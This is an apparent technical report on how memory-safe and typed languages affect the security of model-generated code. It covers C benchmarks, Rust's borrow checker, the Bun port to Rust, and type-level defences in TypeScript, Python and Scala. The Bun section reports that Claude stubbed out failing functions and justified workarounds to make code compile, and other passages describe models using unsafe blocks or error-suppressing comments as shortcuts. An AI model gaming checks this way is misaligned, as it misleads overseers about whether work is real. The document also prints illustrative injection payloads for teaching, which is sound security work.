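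Both groups averaged about two severe bugs per function, which is a lot. The researchers had deliberately made the task difficult, and they counted each pointer that lacked a needed null check. Even so, the result suggests that C was a bigger source of bugs here than Codex was. In the assisted group, people wrote 60% of the code and introduced 63% of the bugs.

### CWEval's memory tasks

Newer models do much better on short tests of memory safety. CWEval has eleven such tasks, all in C. Peng and colleagues detect out-of-bounds accesses by compiling the program with AddressSanitizer, which Mahmud and colleagues also used, and running it on an attack input. ESBMC would count an unchecked `malloc` as an error, but this test would catch it only if the allocation failed during the run.

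For each of the 32 models that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested, the memory-error tasks had a lower vulnerability rate than the other tasks did in any of the five languages. C's high overall rate therefore comes from other weaknesses, such as path traversal and cross-site scripting.

The low rates may not last, however. None of the working programs from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini failed on out-of-bounds reads, but some from OpenAI's newest models in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, did. No other family ended up worse than it started on this weakness. Cannavale and colleagues had also found that the newest proprietary models regressed on it.

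Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always wrote code that was secure against integer overflow, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the highest vulnerability rate among the newest models from each family. Proprietary models had the three highest rates.

There are so few tasks per weakness that a single change in how a model approaches one task can cause a large regression. With 100 programs per task, though, the regression is unlikely to be due to chance. A team using a memory-safe language wouldn't have to worry about the out-of-bounds reads when it upgrades to a new model, because a run-time check would stop them.

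### How much risk memory safety could remove

C comes last in CWEval even without the memory tasks, so for short functions like these, memory safety would remove almost none of C's excess risk. In Kharma and colleagues' C programs, SonarQube likewise found far more problems with cryptography and certificates than with buffers. Tihanyi and colleagues' results can't show how much of C's risk comes from memory errors, because ESBMC looks almost entirely for pointer, array and arithmetic errors and could pass a program that contains an SQL injection.

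Large programs are different. According to *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026), memory errors are still the largest class of serious vulnerabilities in C and C++ software. Sandoval and colleagues cite them as about 70% of the weaknesses that Microsoft catalogues each year. Both findings describe mostly human-written code, but there are reasons to expect a similar pattern in code written by models.

Some memory errors need more code than a short function contains. *Revelio* (2026), which presents a system for finding memory errors in whole codebases, distinguishes spatial errors, such as reading past the end of a buffer, from temporal errors, such as using a buffer after freeing it. A spatial error fits in one line, while a temporal error needs one piece of code that frees the memory and another that still uses it.

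Studies of short programs found few temporal errors, in which a program uses freed or expired memory. These errors account for 0.6% of the violations that Tihanyi and colleagues found, and CodeQL reported only three cases of use after free in the 1,625 files of *LLM-CSEC*. Yet in the shopping-list experiment, where a dozen functions shared the same data, 24 of the 29 assisted students stored a name in a way that could cause a temporal error. Use after free is common in released software. *LLM-CSEC* counted 4,333 CVEs for it in the US National Vulnerability Database in October 2024, compared with 2,242 for the classic buffer overflow.

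Static analysers may miss more of the temporal errors, and the students' programs would fail only if a caller freed the name. A larger program also gives a model more chances to make every other kind of mistake. A permission check can likewise be missing because each function relies on another to do it. The share of memory errors probably rises with program size, but none of these studies shows by how much.

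Some newer results suggest that models can keep track of memory in programs of moderate size. Byrnes asked models to write the memory rules that a C program follows in a form that a testing tool could check. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on the first attempt for 90% of the small and medium-sized programs, compared with 65% for the older GPT-4o. Models have also become good at finding flaws in large codebases. *Look Here, Then Decide* describes a single run in which an OpenAI model confirmed and patched 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, which is mostly written in C, for about $1,280 each. Some of these vulnerabilities may not have been memory errors.

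A team that has to stay with C can reduce the risk with tools. In *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code*, Sriram, Pradhan and Saha (2026) gave small models 5,000 C tasks and returned errors found by the compiler, CodeQL and KLEE, which searches for inputs that make a program fail. The share of CodeLlama 7B's programs with a security defect fell from 49% to 19%. A stronger model would probably do better, but repair still depends on the tools finding the error and the model fixing it correctly. A language that checks every array access stops an out-of-bounds write even if nobody has noticed the bug.

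## Generated Rust: what the compiler rejects and what unsafe code lets back in

Rust is the main alternative to C and C++ for programs that can't use a garbage collector. Its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that models write in C. The model's replacement code may be correct, or it may use an unsafe block and bring the same error back.

### How the borrow checker rejects a use after free

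In the shopping-list experiment, most students who used Codex stored the address of an item's name instead of copying the text. The list then reads freed memory if the caller frees the name. A direct Rust version of that mistake looks like this:

```rust
struct Item<'a> {
    name: &'a str,
}

fn add_item<'a>(list: &mut Vec<Item<'a>>, name: &'a str) {
    list.push(Item { name });
}

fn main() {
    let mut list = Vec::new();
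    let name = String::from("milk");
    add_item(&mut list, &name);
    drop(name);                      // free(name) in C
    println!("{}", list[0].name);
}
```

The compiler finds the error in four steps:

1. The `'a` is a lifetime, a label for the part of the program in which a reference has to stay valid. A Rust struct that stores a reference must declare one, whereas C's `char *` carries no such information.
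2. The signature of `add_item` puts the same label on the list's items and on `name`. A name in the list therefore has to stay valid for as long as the program uses the list.
3. `main` passes a reference to `name`, which starts a borrow. The last line reads the list, so the borrow has to last until then.
4. `drop(name)` takes ownership of the text and frees it before the last line. A program can't give a value away while a borrow of it is still in use, so the compiler stops.

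Shortened, the message is:

```
error[E0505]: cannot move out of `name` because it is borrowed
    add_item(&mut list, &name);       borrow of `name` occurs here
    drop(name);                       move out of `name` occurs here
    println!("{}", list[0].name);     borrow later used here
```

Rust's compiler checks one function at a time and relies on signatures for the information it needs about other functions. Omitting `'a` from the signature of `add_item` doesn't bypass the check, because the compiler then rejects the line that stores the name.

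The `sprintf` overflow from the same experiment has no direct counterpart in safe Rust. The usual replacement, `format!`, allocates as much memory as the text needs.

### What a model can do with the error message

The message points to three lines, but the best repair is usually in a fourth, the declaration of `Item`. Several changes satisfy the compiler, and they have very different results:

| Change | Result at run time |
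|---|---|
| Copy the text into a `String` that the list owns | correct, using slightly more memory |
| Give the list the original `String` and delete the call to `drop` | correct |
| Make the text permanent with `Box::leak` | no memory error, but the program never frees the text |
| Store a raw pointer and follow it in an unsafe block | reads freed memory |

The first change is the Rust version of C's `strdup`. The last one restores the C program almost exactly:

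```rust
struct Item {
    name: *const str,
}
// ...
println!("{}", unsafe { &*list[0].name });
```

A raw pointer has no lifetime, so the borrow checker no longer connects the list to the text. The program compiles, and it may print "milk" in a test if nothing has reused the memory yet.

`Box::leak` is less dangerous because leaking memory doesn't let an attacker read another user's data. But Rust's guarantee doesn't cover memory leaks, and a server that leaks a little memory on every request will eventually run out. An attacker can make this happen sooner by sending requests quickly.

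*AdaTrans* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how models handle a similar error. The C program reads words in a loop and stores their addresses, and the model's Rust version does the same with references. Each word lasts only until the end of its loop iteration, so the compiler reports that it "does not live long enough". The fix is to change the list from `Vec<&str>`, which holds references, to `Vec<String>`, which holds the words themselves. According to the paper, general-purpose models often change irrelevant code first, such as how the program reads input. When that fails, they wrap code in an unsafe block or call `Box::leak`.

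Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to training data, since public systems code contains many unsafe blocks to imitate. Their experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so a current model may well use `Vec<String>` straight away. The risk of unsafe code remains whenever the proper fix requires redesigning a data structure and the shortcut takes one line.

### The compile-and-repair loop

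Coding agents normally run the compiler themselves and keep editing until the errors are gone, which is the main argument for pairing them with a strict language. Matsakis, a long-time designer of Rust, calls the language a "really good fit" for such agents in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* (2026). An error that appears within seconds, with line numbers, is much easier to act on than a crash report from a customer.

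AdaTrans translates C programs into Rust using a repair loop. It compiles each attempt, runs it on test inputs, and sorts any failure into one of three groups. It then sets the model's sampling temperature to suit the group. Syntax errors get a low temperature because they have few sensible repairs. Ownership errors get a moderate one so that the model tries different ways of managing memory. Programs that compile but print the wrong output get the highest. AdaTrans also looks up repair advice that matches the error and adds it to the prompt.

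The loop ends when it runs out of attempts or finds a program that meets two conditions:

```
the Rust compiler accepts the program
AND, for every test input, it prints the same output as the C program
```

Neither condition rules out unsafe code. The raw-pointer version of the shopping list could meet both, since it compiles and its output may be right. To avoid accepting that shortcut as readily as a proper repair, a loop like this needs a separate rule against unsafe blocks, or advice that steers the model away from them.

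### Very little evidence on vulnerability rates

None of the language comparisons in the earlier sections, including CWEval's, covers Rust. CyberSecEval, a benchmark that Meta published in 2023, includes Rust among its eight languages. But Meta built the coding tasks from open-source code that its own pattern-matching detector had flagged, and it used the same detector to judge the models' answers. A lower vulnerability rate for Rust than for C could therefore be due to the detector's weaker rules for Rust instead of safer code.

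Models already did well on CWEval's short memory tasks in C, so a Rust version would probably show only a small benefit from memory safety. Larger programs give the borrow checker more errors to catch. The best evidence on larger programs comes from translating existing ones into Rust, but most of it counts unsafe code or bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

### Translating C into Rust

Rule-based tools could translate C into Rust before language models could. The best known, c2rust, produces Rust that behaves the same way as the original C but relies heavily on unsafe blocks, so the translation keeps the original's memory errors. It can still be a useful start, because a person or model can then replace the unsafe parts one at a time.

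Liu and colleagues tested AdaTrans on 104 problems from programming contests held after GPT-4o mini's training data ended. The results are averages over three runs:

| Measure | AdaTrans |
|---|---|
| Programs that compile | 95.5% |
| Programs that also give the right output | 81.1% |
| Files that contain unsafe code | 1.2% |

The strongest of the other model-based tools gave the right output for about 21% of the problems. Sampling GPT-4o mini repeatedly without feedback did better, but even with 100 attempts per problem, the chance that at least one was right was only 71%. So compiler messages and test results help this model more than a large number of new attempts.

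The gap between the first two rows also matters for security. Around 15% of the programs that compiled gave a wrong answer on at least one test. The borrow checker had accepted their memory management, but it can't detect a wrong comparison or a skipped step.

The low figure for unsafe code shows that a translation loop can avoid the shortcut on programs like these, which read text, calculate something and print a result. They have little legitimate need for unsafe code because, unlike much real systems software, they don't call C libraries or control hardware.

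Bedell, Siavash and Moin (2026), in *LLM4C2Rust*, chose more realistic programs, seven of the GNU Coreutils (the standard command-line tools on Linux), including `cat`, `head`, `tail` and `split`. Their system cuts each C program into blocks and translates them into Rust that may at first be unsafe. It then finds relevant passages in the Rust documentation and a reference on compiler errors, and gives them to the model to use when revising the code. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and o3-mini.

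They judge safety by three counts, all of which should fall during the revision:

- places where the program follows a raw pointer
- unsafe type casts, which reinterpret a value as another type
- lines of unsafe code

Bedell and colleagues compare the improvements described in the model's output with those the compiler confirms. The added documentation generally improved correctness and security. The final Rust versions of several of the seven programs dereferenced no raw pointers and had no unsafe casts. Bedell and colleagues contrast these results with an earlier system that improved the safety of lines of code by 24% and of type casts by only 8%.

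A program with a count of zero for pointers and casts can still contain unsafe code, because calling a C function is also unsafe. Nor do these counts measure how often code is vulnerable, since many unsafe lines may all be correct and a single wrong one can let an attacker take over the program. They do show how much code a person has to check by hand. Rust has an advantage over C here because the compiler's guarantees cover the rest of the program, provided the unsafe code is correct.

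### Why Bun moved from Zig to Rust

The largest public test of a model writing Rust is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript outside the browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026), who created Bun, describes porting it with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. His account is unusually detailed, including about what went wrong, but his employer, Anthropic, develops Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so it had an interest in the port's success.

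Bun's original code was 535,496 lines of Zig, a newer language in which the programmer manages memory by hand, as in C. JavaScript values have a garbage collector, and the Zig code had to keep track of both kinds of memory at once. Sumner lists bugs that came out of this mixture:

- A JavaScript program could reset a compression stream while a background thread was still writing to it, and the thread then used freed memory.
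- A user's function could run in the middle of sending network messages and change the socket, after which Bun wrote past the end of a buffer.
- The parser for style sheets could free the same memory twice.

The team was already running its tests with AddressSanitizer and continuously feeding Bun random programs to find crashes. In Zig, the programmer writes a `defer` statement wherever a value needs cleaning up, and can forget one or write it twice. A Rust type can define its cleanup once, and the compiler inserts it wherever a value of that type goes out of scope. Sumner had planned to imitate this in Zig with a style guide and special pointer types, but he preferred compiler errors because they don't depend on a reviewer noticing a broken rule.

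### How Claude ported Bun

Sumner wanted the Rust code to look like the Zig code, file by file, with improvements left for later. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Claude then proposed how long the value in each field of every data structure should live. Rust's borrow checker needs this information, which C and Zig programs leave implicit.

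After a trial on three files, up to 64 instances of Claude translated all 1,448 Zig files. One instance wrote each file, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The system produced about 1,300 lines a minute at its fastest, but none of the code worked at that stage.

The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors. Sumner's system saved them to a file, grouped them by package and divided them up for repair, again with two reviewers for each set of repairs. This was the compile-and-repair loop applied to a large program. Told to get every package to compile, Claude began putting stubs, which are empty stand-ins, in place of functions that had errors, and writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behavior stopped a few hours later.

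The other half of the feedback came from Bun's tests, which could run unchanged on the new version because they are in TypeScript. On Linux, about 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and Sumner merged the port on May 14, 2026, eleven days after starting. The models' work would have cost around $165,000 at public prices.

One bug that the reviewers caught shows what the borrow checker can't do at the boundary with another language. To close a pipe, Bun hands it to libuv, a C library, which finishes the job a moment later and then calls a function that frees the memory. Claude's code was essentially this:

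```rust
StdioResult::Buffer(mut pipe) => {
    pipe.close(Subprocess::on_pipe_close)
}
```

`pipe` owns its memory, so Rust frees it at the closing brace. But libuv still has the address and keeps using the freed memory, and the later callback frees it again. The program compiled because Rust's compiler can't check what libuv does with the pointer. The reviewing instance of Claude, which saw only the changed lines and was told to assume they were wrong, found the error.

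The fix was to call `Box::leak(pipe)` before closing. Liu and colleagues describe `Box::leak` as a shortcut, but here it is correct because the callback frees the memory later. Counting `Box::leak` calls or unsafe blocks can't distinguish correct uses from shortcuts.

Sumner reports 19 known regressions from the port, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` runs the expression inside it in every build, but Rust removes `debug_assert!` and its contents from release builds. One removed expression also added a file to a list, so part of the development server stopped working in release builds.

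In another case, Rust's run-time checks limited the damage. The Zig code had an off-by-one error in an array access, and the team had compiled it without bounds checks on macOS and Linux. The port copied the error. It also set a block size too low, which made real projects reach the faulty line. The Rust version panicked instead of writing past the end of the array. Zig would have done the same with its safety checks on, so this protection came from a build setting as much as from the language.

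### The unsafe blocks in Bun

A week after the merge, Bun (2026) published an AI-generated audit of the new code that counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. For the most important questions, two classifiers judged each block separately, and an adjudicator settled their disagreements by reading the code. Anyone can reproduce the total with one search command, but the judgements about what to do with each block depend on the models' reading of the code. The audit sorts the blocks into 15 patterns, and for 11 of them the split between removable and permanent blocks is an estimate.

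Three causes account for two-thirds of the unsafe blocks: performance, habits carried over from Zig, and calls to C and C++ libraries. According to the audit, about 9,300 blocks, or 70%, could become safe code and about 4,000 would have to stay. A block counts as removed only if no safe code could then cause undefined behaviour in a release build, so wrapping it in a function with a safe-sounding name isn't enough.

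The first item on the audit's list of repairs, which doesn't reduce the count, covers "safe functions that are wrong today", meaning functions that other code can call without an unsafe block but that can still lead to undefined behaviour. For example, in one of the two most common patterns in the audit, a function converts a read-only reference into a writable one. A caller could use such a function twice and get two writable references to the same list. Adding an element through one may then leave the other pointing to freed memory, as in the earlier `scores` program, but the unsafe conversion prevents the borrow checker from detecting this.

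By July 8, according to Sumner, the code still had about 13,000 `unsafe` keywords. Unsafe code made up about 27,000 of 780,000 lines, or 3.5%, and 78% of the blocks were a single line, such as a call to a C library. The Zig version had no such markings because any line could cause a memory error. The port therefore reduced the code that needs checking for memory errors to a small part of the total, even before any cleanup. But the small share is reassuring only if the functions around the unsafe lines are sound, and the audit found that some weren't.

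### The Rust version since its release

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, switched to the Rust version of Bun in June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by searching the installed program for Bun's version number, which was 1.4.0 when the latest public release was still 1.3.14. The stable release followed on August 20 (Bun, 2026). *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026), dated October 10, lists another 166 fixed issues. By the end of that month the current version was 1.4.4, according to *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026).

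Bun 1.4.4 fixed flaws from Bun's October security advisories, including one in the decoder for Brotli, a compression format. The Hacker News' *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun* (2026) reports that the same flaw affected Node.js, several Python packages and the network proxy Envoy, and that researchers had used it to run their own code on one build of Node.js. The decoder is a C library that all these programs share, and rewriting Bun in Rust did not change it.

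Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that were absent from the first Rust version. In a test that bundled the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. Automatic cleanup contributed to the drop, as did better leak detection that the team added at the same time. Prisma, a database company that uses Bun, had run into a memory leak and a database connection pool that stopped working after a pause. Sumner quotes one of its engineers as saying that the Rust version handled both. The pool had been counting dead connections as live, which isn't a memory error, so the borrow checker can't explain every improvement.

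Some users are unhappy with the project's management. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen complains that Sumner announced release dates and missed them, starting with July 7, and that more than 5,000 proposals for changes are open. In one month, a bot made 15,800 of the commits and Sumner made 790. These complaints matter for security because someone has to understand the unsafe code that remains.

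The port shows that a 2026 model can get a program of this size past the borrow checker, with thousands of unsafe blocks, when it has a large test suite and separate reviewers. None of this gives a vulnerability rate, because Sumner's bug count includes miscoloured help text as well as crashes, and nobody has published a count of exploitable flaws in comparable Zig and Rust versions.

### Soundness bugs

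Safe Rust code depends on unsafe code underneath it. Adding an element to a list, for example, uses raw pointer operations inside the standard library. A function is sound if safe code cannot cause undefined behaviour by calling it, whatever the arguments. A soundness bug breaks that guarantee, so safe code can trigger a memory error that its author did not introduce.

This invented function replaces a value with a new one that the caller calculates from it:

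```rust
pub fn update<T>(slot: &mut T, change: impl FnOnce(T) -> T) {
    unsafe {
        let old = std::ptr::read(slot);    // a second owner
        let new = change(old);
        std::ptr::write(slot, new);
    }
}
```

`read` copies the value's bytes without removing it from its place, so for a moment two variables own the same memory. Normally `write` then overwrites the original and everything is in order. But the caller's function may panic:

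```rust
let mut name = String::from("milk");
update(&mut name, |_| panic!());
```

During a panic, Rust by default frees the values it abandons, so it frees the text twice, once as `old` and again as `name`. The caller's two lines contain no unsafe code, and neither the compiler nor an ordinary test of `update` would reveal a problem.

Microsoft's FORGE Lab found errors of this kind in Rust's own standard library. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, describes several, including some that a program written entirely in safe Rust can trigger. The lab found them with Hyenas, a research version of its AI vulnerability scanner, and Bae groups them by what the unsafe code wrongly relied on:

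- **Code that doesn't panic.** The `update` function above makes this mistake.
- **Correct code from the user.** For example, unsafe code might allocate memory for as many elements as a user's type reports, and then write every element it receives. A type that reports the wrong number is only a bug in safe code, but here it would cause an overflow.
- **A reliable system underneath.** Unsafe code may assume that the operating system always returns sensible values, such as a length that fits the buffer.

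Bae and colleagues had earlier searched 43,000 Rust packages for such errors with an analyser called Rudra. According to Georgia Tech, it found 264 previously unknown memory-safety bugs, two of them in the standard library. Years later, some of the most experienced Rust programmers, who write and review the standard library, still find the first two mistakes difficult to avoid. Models asked to get thousands of unsafe blocks past a compiler are unlikely to avoid them all. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* describes a project to prove the library's unsafe code correct. The project still has open problems with generic functions and concurrency.

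The compiler has soundness bugs too. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) explains an October 2026 report of a program that puts a short-lived reference into a field meant for long-lived data, then reads it after the memory is freed. In December, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reported tests of four ways of using models to find flaws that don't cause crashes. According to *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026), the team asked Claude to prove that safe Rust is type-safe, and it returned dozens of counterexamples, including a five-line program that reads freed memory.

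These compiler bugs probably add little risk to ordinary generated code. The Rust project considers the October bug high priority but says that exploiting it takes deliberately malicious code. The bugs matter more to someone who runs strangers' code and relies on the compiler to contain it.

Soundness bugs also distort comparisons of CVE counts. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, warns that people treat potential memory errors differently in these languages. In Rust, a library function has a bug if safe code could use it to cause a memory error, even if no existing program does. By that standard, almost any C function that takes a pointer would have a bug. But nobody files a CVE against `strcpy` for overflowing a small buffer, because the fault lies with the program that called it.

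Errors in safe code can also cause harm when unsafe code uses the resulting values. Openwall (2026) published an AI-assisted audit of Rust packages that included only problems reproduced by running the code. The findings included soundness bugs and cases where a truncated integer reached an unsafe block. In Rust, converting 4,295,229,440 to a 32-bit number with `as` silently gives 262,144, the size that made the C image loader allocate too little memory. If an unsafe block then writes the full amount, it causes the same overflow. The audit also found crashes and ordinary logic errors, and six of its findings were in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

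### Android as a benchmark

Google's Android figures give an idea of how much these exceptions matter in mostly human-written Rust. Several years ago, Google began writing new Android code in memory-safe languages, without rewriting most of the old code. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025.

In November 2025, Google's security team compared Android's Rust code with its C and C++ code. The team had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, and had fixed it before release. The historical rate for Android's C and C++ code was about 1,000 per million lines.

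The true ratio may be lower than 5,000. Attackers and researchers have had much longer to examine the C and C++ code, and a single case is too few to give a precise rate. But even if people had found only 1 in 100 of these vulnerabilities in the Rust code, and all of them in the C and C++ code, Rust's density would still be 50 times lower.

Android's Rust code has had very few memory vulnerabilities, even though about 4% of it is inside unsafe blocks, close to the share in Bun. Bun's unsafe code may not be as good, because Android's programmers mostly wrote theirs in Rust from the start, while Claude translated Bun's from a language that allows unsafe operations anywhere.

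## Static types in TypeScript, Python and Scala

TypeScript, Python and Scala (a statically typed language that runs on the Java virtual machine) are all memory safe. A type checker can help prevent flaws such as SQL injection, but only if the code gives user input a different type from the programmer's own text, and models rarely do this unless asked.

### Types as security rules

A type checker has no rules about attacks. If a database function accepts any string, it also accepts a query with a visitor's name glued into it:

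```python
def run(sql: str, *values: object) -> None: ...

run("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")    # accepted
```

Since version 3.11, Python has had a narrower type, `LiteralString`, for text that comes from the source code itself:

```python
def run(sql: LiteralString, *values: object) -> None: ...

run("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")    # rejected
run("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = %s", name)          # accepted
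```

The visitor's name has the type `str`, and joining it to a literal gives another `str`. A type checker that supports `LiteralString` therefore rejects the first call and accepts the second, which sends the name separately.

A distinct type can also mark text that the program has already made safe. In this TypeScript example, `SafeHtml` is an ordinary string with a label that exists only for the type checker:

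```typescript
type SafeHtml = string & { readonly safe: true };

function escape(text: string): SafeHtml { /* replaces < with &lt; and so on */ }
function show(html: SafeHtml) { element.innerHTML = html; }

show(name);            // rejected
show(escape(name));    // accepted
```

Types can separate other values that are easy to confuse, such as a password and its hash. They can also enforce a permission check, if the function that loads an invoice requires a value that only the check can produce. But the type only shows that a value came from the right function, not that the function is correct. If `escape` misses a dangerous character, the program still compiles and every page that uses `escape` is open to attack.

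### Casts, `any` and missing annotations

TypeScript offers several ways around the rule:

```typescript
show(name as SafeHtml);           // a cast
show(name as any);                // any is compatible with everything
function greet(n) { show(n); }    // n has no annotation, so its type is any
```

All three put the visitor's text on the page unescaped. *Refinement Types for TypeScript* (2016) explains that TypeScript deliberately gives up soundness (the guarantee that accepted programs never use a value as the wrong type) to stay compatible with existing JavaScript.

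The last case, an unannotated function parameter, is the easiest to miss, because TypeScript infers the types of unannotated local variables but treats unannotated parameters as `any`. In *Dynamic Program Slices Change How Developers Diagnose Gradual Run-Time Type Errors* (2025), 30 people tried to name the types in a short program without an editor's help, and half of them made mistakes about `any`. TypeScript's strict setting makes a missing parameter annotation an error but still allows casts and an explicit `any`.

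A comment can also suppress an error on the next line. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes coding agents that add types to old JavaScript projects. When an agent can't resolve an error without changing the program's behaviour, it inserts the comment `@ts-expect-error` and marks suspected bugs for a person to review. This use is reasonable, but an agent told only to make the errors disappear could use the same comment to hide an injection flaw, as it could use an unsafe block in Rust.

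Python has its own `Any` and `cast`, and the interpreter ignores annotations, so `LiteralString` has no effect unless someone runs a type checker. TypeScript programs can also run unchecked, because Bun and recent versions of Node.js remove the types without checking them.

### Data from outside the program

After each edit, *AgenticTyper* converts the code to plain JavaScript and compares the result with the earlier version. The conversion removes types, so adding one should not change the result, and any difference means that the agent has altered the program's behaviour.

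For security, the disappearance is a problem. Suppose a website emails people a secret token for resetting their password and looks it up in MongoDB, a widely used database:

```typescript
const body = request.body as { token: string };
const user = await users.findOne({ resetToken: body.token });
```

An attacker can send an object instead of a string:

```json
{ "token": { "$ne": null } }
```

MongoDB interprets this as "not equal to null" and returns a user who has a reset pending. The attacker can then choose a new password for that account. The type checker accepted the program because the cast declares the token to be a string, but nothing compares this declaration with the data that arrives. The program has to do that itself:

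```typescript
if (typeof request.body.token !== "string") return response.sendStatus(400);
```

Go and Rust programs usually decode such requests into a declared structure, and the decoder returns an error if a field has the wrong type. TypeScript programs need an explicit check or a validation library for the same protection.

### Type-constrained decoding

A type checker normally judges a finished program. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, apply TypeScript's rules while the model is still writing. A model produces code one token at a time, and their method adds a check to each step:

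```
repeat until the program is complete:
    the model gives every possible next token a probability
    draw a token
    if the text so far plus this token can still become a well-typed program:
        add it to the program
    otherwise:
        set its probability to zero and draw again
```

An ordinary compiler can't do the check in the middle, because it would reject almost every unfinished program. In one of their examples, the model has written this much of a function that tests whether a text contains a whole number:

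```typescript
const num = Number(text);
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

`parseInt` requires a string, but `num` is a number. The method accepts or rejects possible continuations as follows:

| Continuation | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `;` | rejected | the parenthesis is still open |
| `ber` | rejected | no variable is called `number` |
| `()` | rejected | `num` is not a function |
| `, 10)` | rejected | the first argument is not a string |
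| `.toString()` | accepted | the argument is now a string |

The method finds the last option by searching through the operations available on a number until it reaches a string. Without the constraint, CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, which doesn't compile.

Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. On average, only 6% of the compile errors were syntax errors and the other 94% were type errors. Enforcing correct syntax alone would therefore achieve little. The table covers the programs that the models wrote from scratch:

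| | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 3,816 | 2,304 |
| Failed to compile, no constraint | 292 | 248 |
| Failed to compile, with type constraint | 94 | 117 |
| Average reduction per model | 75% | 52% |
| Best possible reduction from syntax rules alone | 9% | 5% |

The share of programs that passed their functional tests rose much less, by 3.5% in relative terms. Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest model, improved from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval and from 76.3% to 76.6% on MBPP. The relative gain was 5% for translating Python into TypeScript and 37% for repairing programs that didn't compile. Generation took 39% longer on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP.

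Some of the improvement may come from a second attempt rather than from the constraint. Because the method supports only part of TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues first generated each program without the constraint, then generated a new one with it only if the first failed to compile.

The 94% figure is a share of compile errors, and most failing programs did compile. Among the programs written from scratch, compile errors account for about 18% of the failures on HumanEval and 27% on MBPP. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025) nevertheless applies the figure to failures in general, inviting readers to imagine their projects "if 94% of your failures went away". Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, cites GitHub's article in arguing that typed languages act as guardrails for generated code, including against missing validation,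 but doesn't test the claim.

None of these experiments measured security, and type-constrained decoding would allow a query built by joining strings. It might help with a function like `show`, since the search for a way to turn a `string` into `SafeHtml` would lead to `escape`, but only if the method also ruled out casts. Mündler and colleagues didn't test this.

Types in the prompt can also help a model while it writes the code. *MultiPL-E* (2022) tested OpenAI's early model Codex, whose performance fell by 2.5% when `any` replaced the precise types in TypeScript prompts. Removing the type annotations from Python prompts had no significant effect. Skipping the type check before running the TypeScript programs hardly changed the pass rate, so the checker had mostly rejected programs that would have failed anyway.

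### TypePilot

Sternfeld, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2025), in *TypePilot*, tested whether types can make generated code more secure. They chose Scala because it lets programmers express detailed rules as types. Their system calls the same model three times:

1. The model writes a Scala program for the task.
2. A second instance lists the program's vulnerabilities, without writing any code.
3. A third instance receives the task, the program and the list, and rewrites the program using Scala's type system to remove the vulnerabilities.

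They compared this with a plain request for a program, and with a single prompt that asked for safe code and recommended the same type features. The published results cover Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and CodeLlama 70B.

Four tasks tested how programs deal with unusual input: averaging ages, calculating Fibonacci numbers, multiplying matrices and applying a filter to a matrix. Five tested injection: two web pages that display a visitor's text, two programs that run a system command, and one that builds a redirect address. Sternfeld and colleagues judged the programs by hand. The totals below count partial successes as failures:

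| | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for safe types | TypePilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual inputs handled | 6 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Safe from injection | 1 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Safe from injection and working | 1 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

Using Scala was evidently not enough, because with the plain prompt the models used general types such as `String` and `Int`, which don't let the compiler check whether a value is valid. For example, a function that averages a list of integers accepts an age of −5. TypePilot's version takes a list of `Age` values, which the program can create only from numbers between 0 and 120.

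For the program that searches for a file by name, TypePilot's code is essentially this:

```scala
case class Filename(value: String)

object Filename {
  private val allowed = "[a-zA-Z0-9._-]+".r
  def apply(text: String): Option[Filename] =
    if (allowed.matches(text)) Some(new Filename(text)) else None
}

def findFile(name: Filename) =
  Seq("find", ".", "-name", name.value).!
```

The pattern check still happens at run time, but the compiler rejects any call that passes a plain string to `findFile`. The caller also has to handle the empty result that `Filename(text)` returns for a forbidden name.

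However, the class's constructor is public, so another part of the program can write `new Filename(text)` and skip the check. Making the constructor private would prevent this.

This example also casts some doubt on the grading. All three plain-prompt programs for the task count as vulnerable, but the one that Sternfeld and colleagues print passes the file name to `find` in the same way, as one item in a list. Scala passes such a list directly to `find` without starting a shell, so text like `x; rm -rf .` is treated only as a file name. The plain prompt may therefore have done better than 1 of 15.

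CodeLlama's matrix filter gave wrong results on ordinary input in every setting, but it accounts for three of TypePilot's 22 successes. Qwen did much better and passed all ten checks on unusual input.

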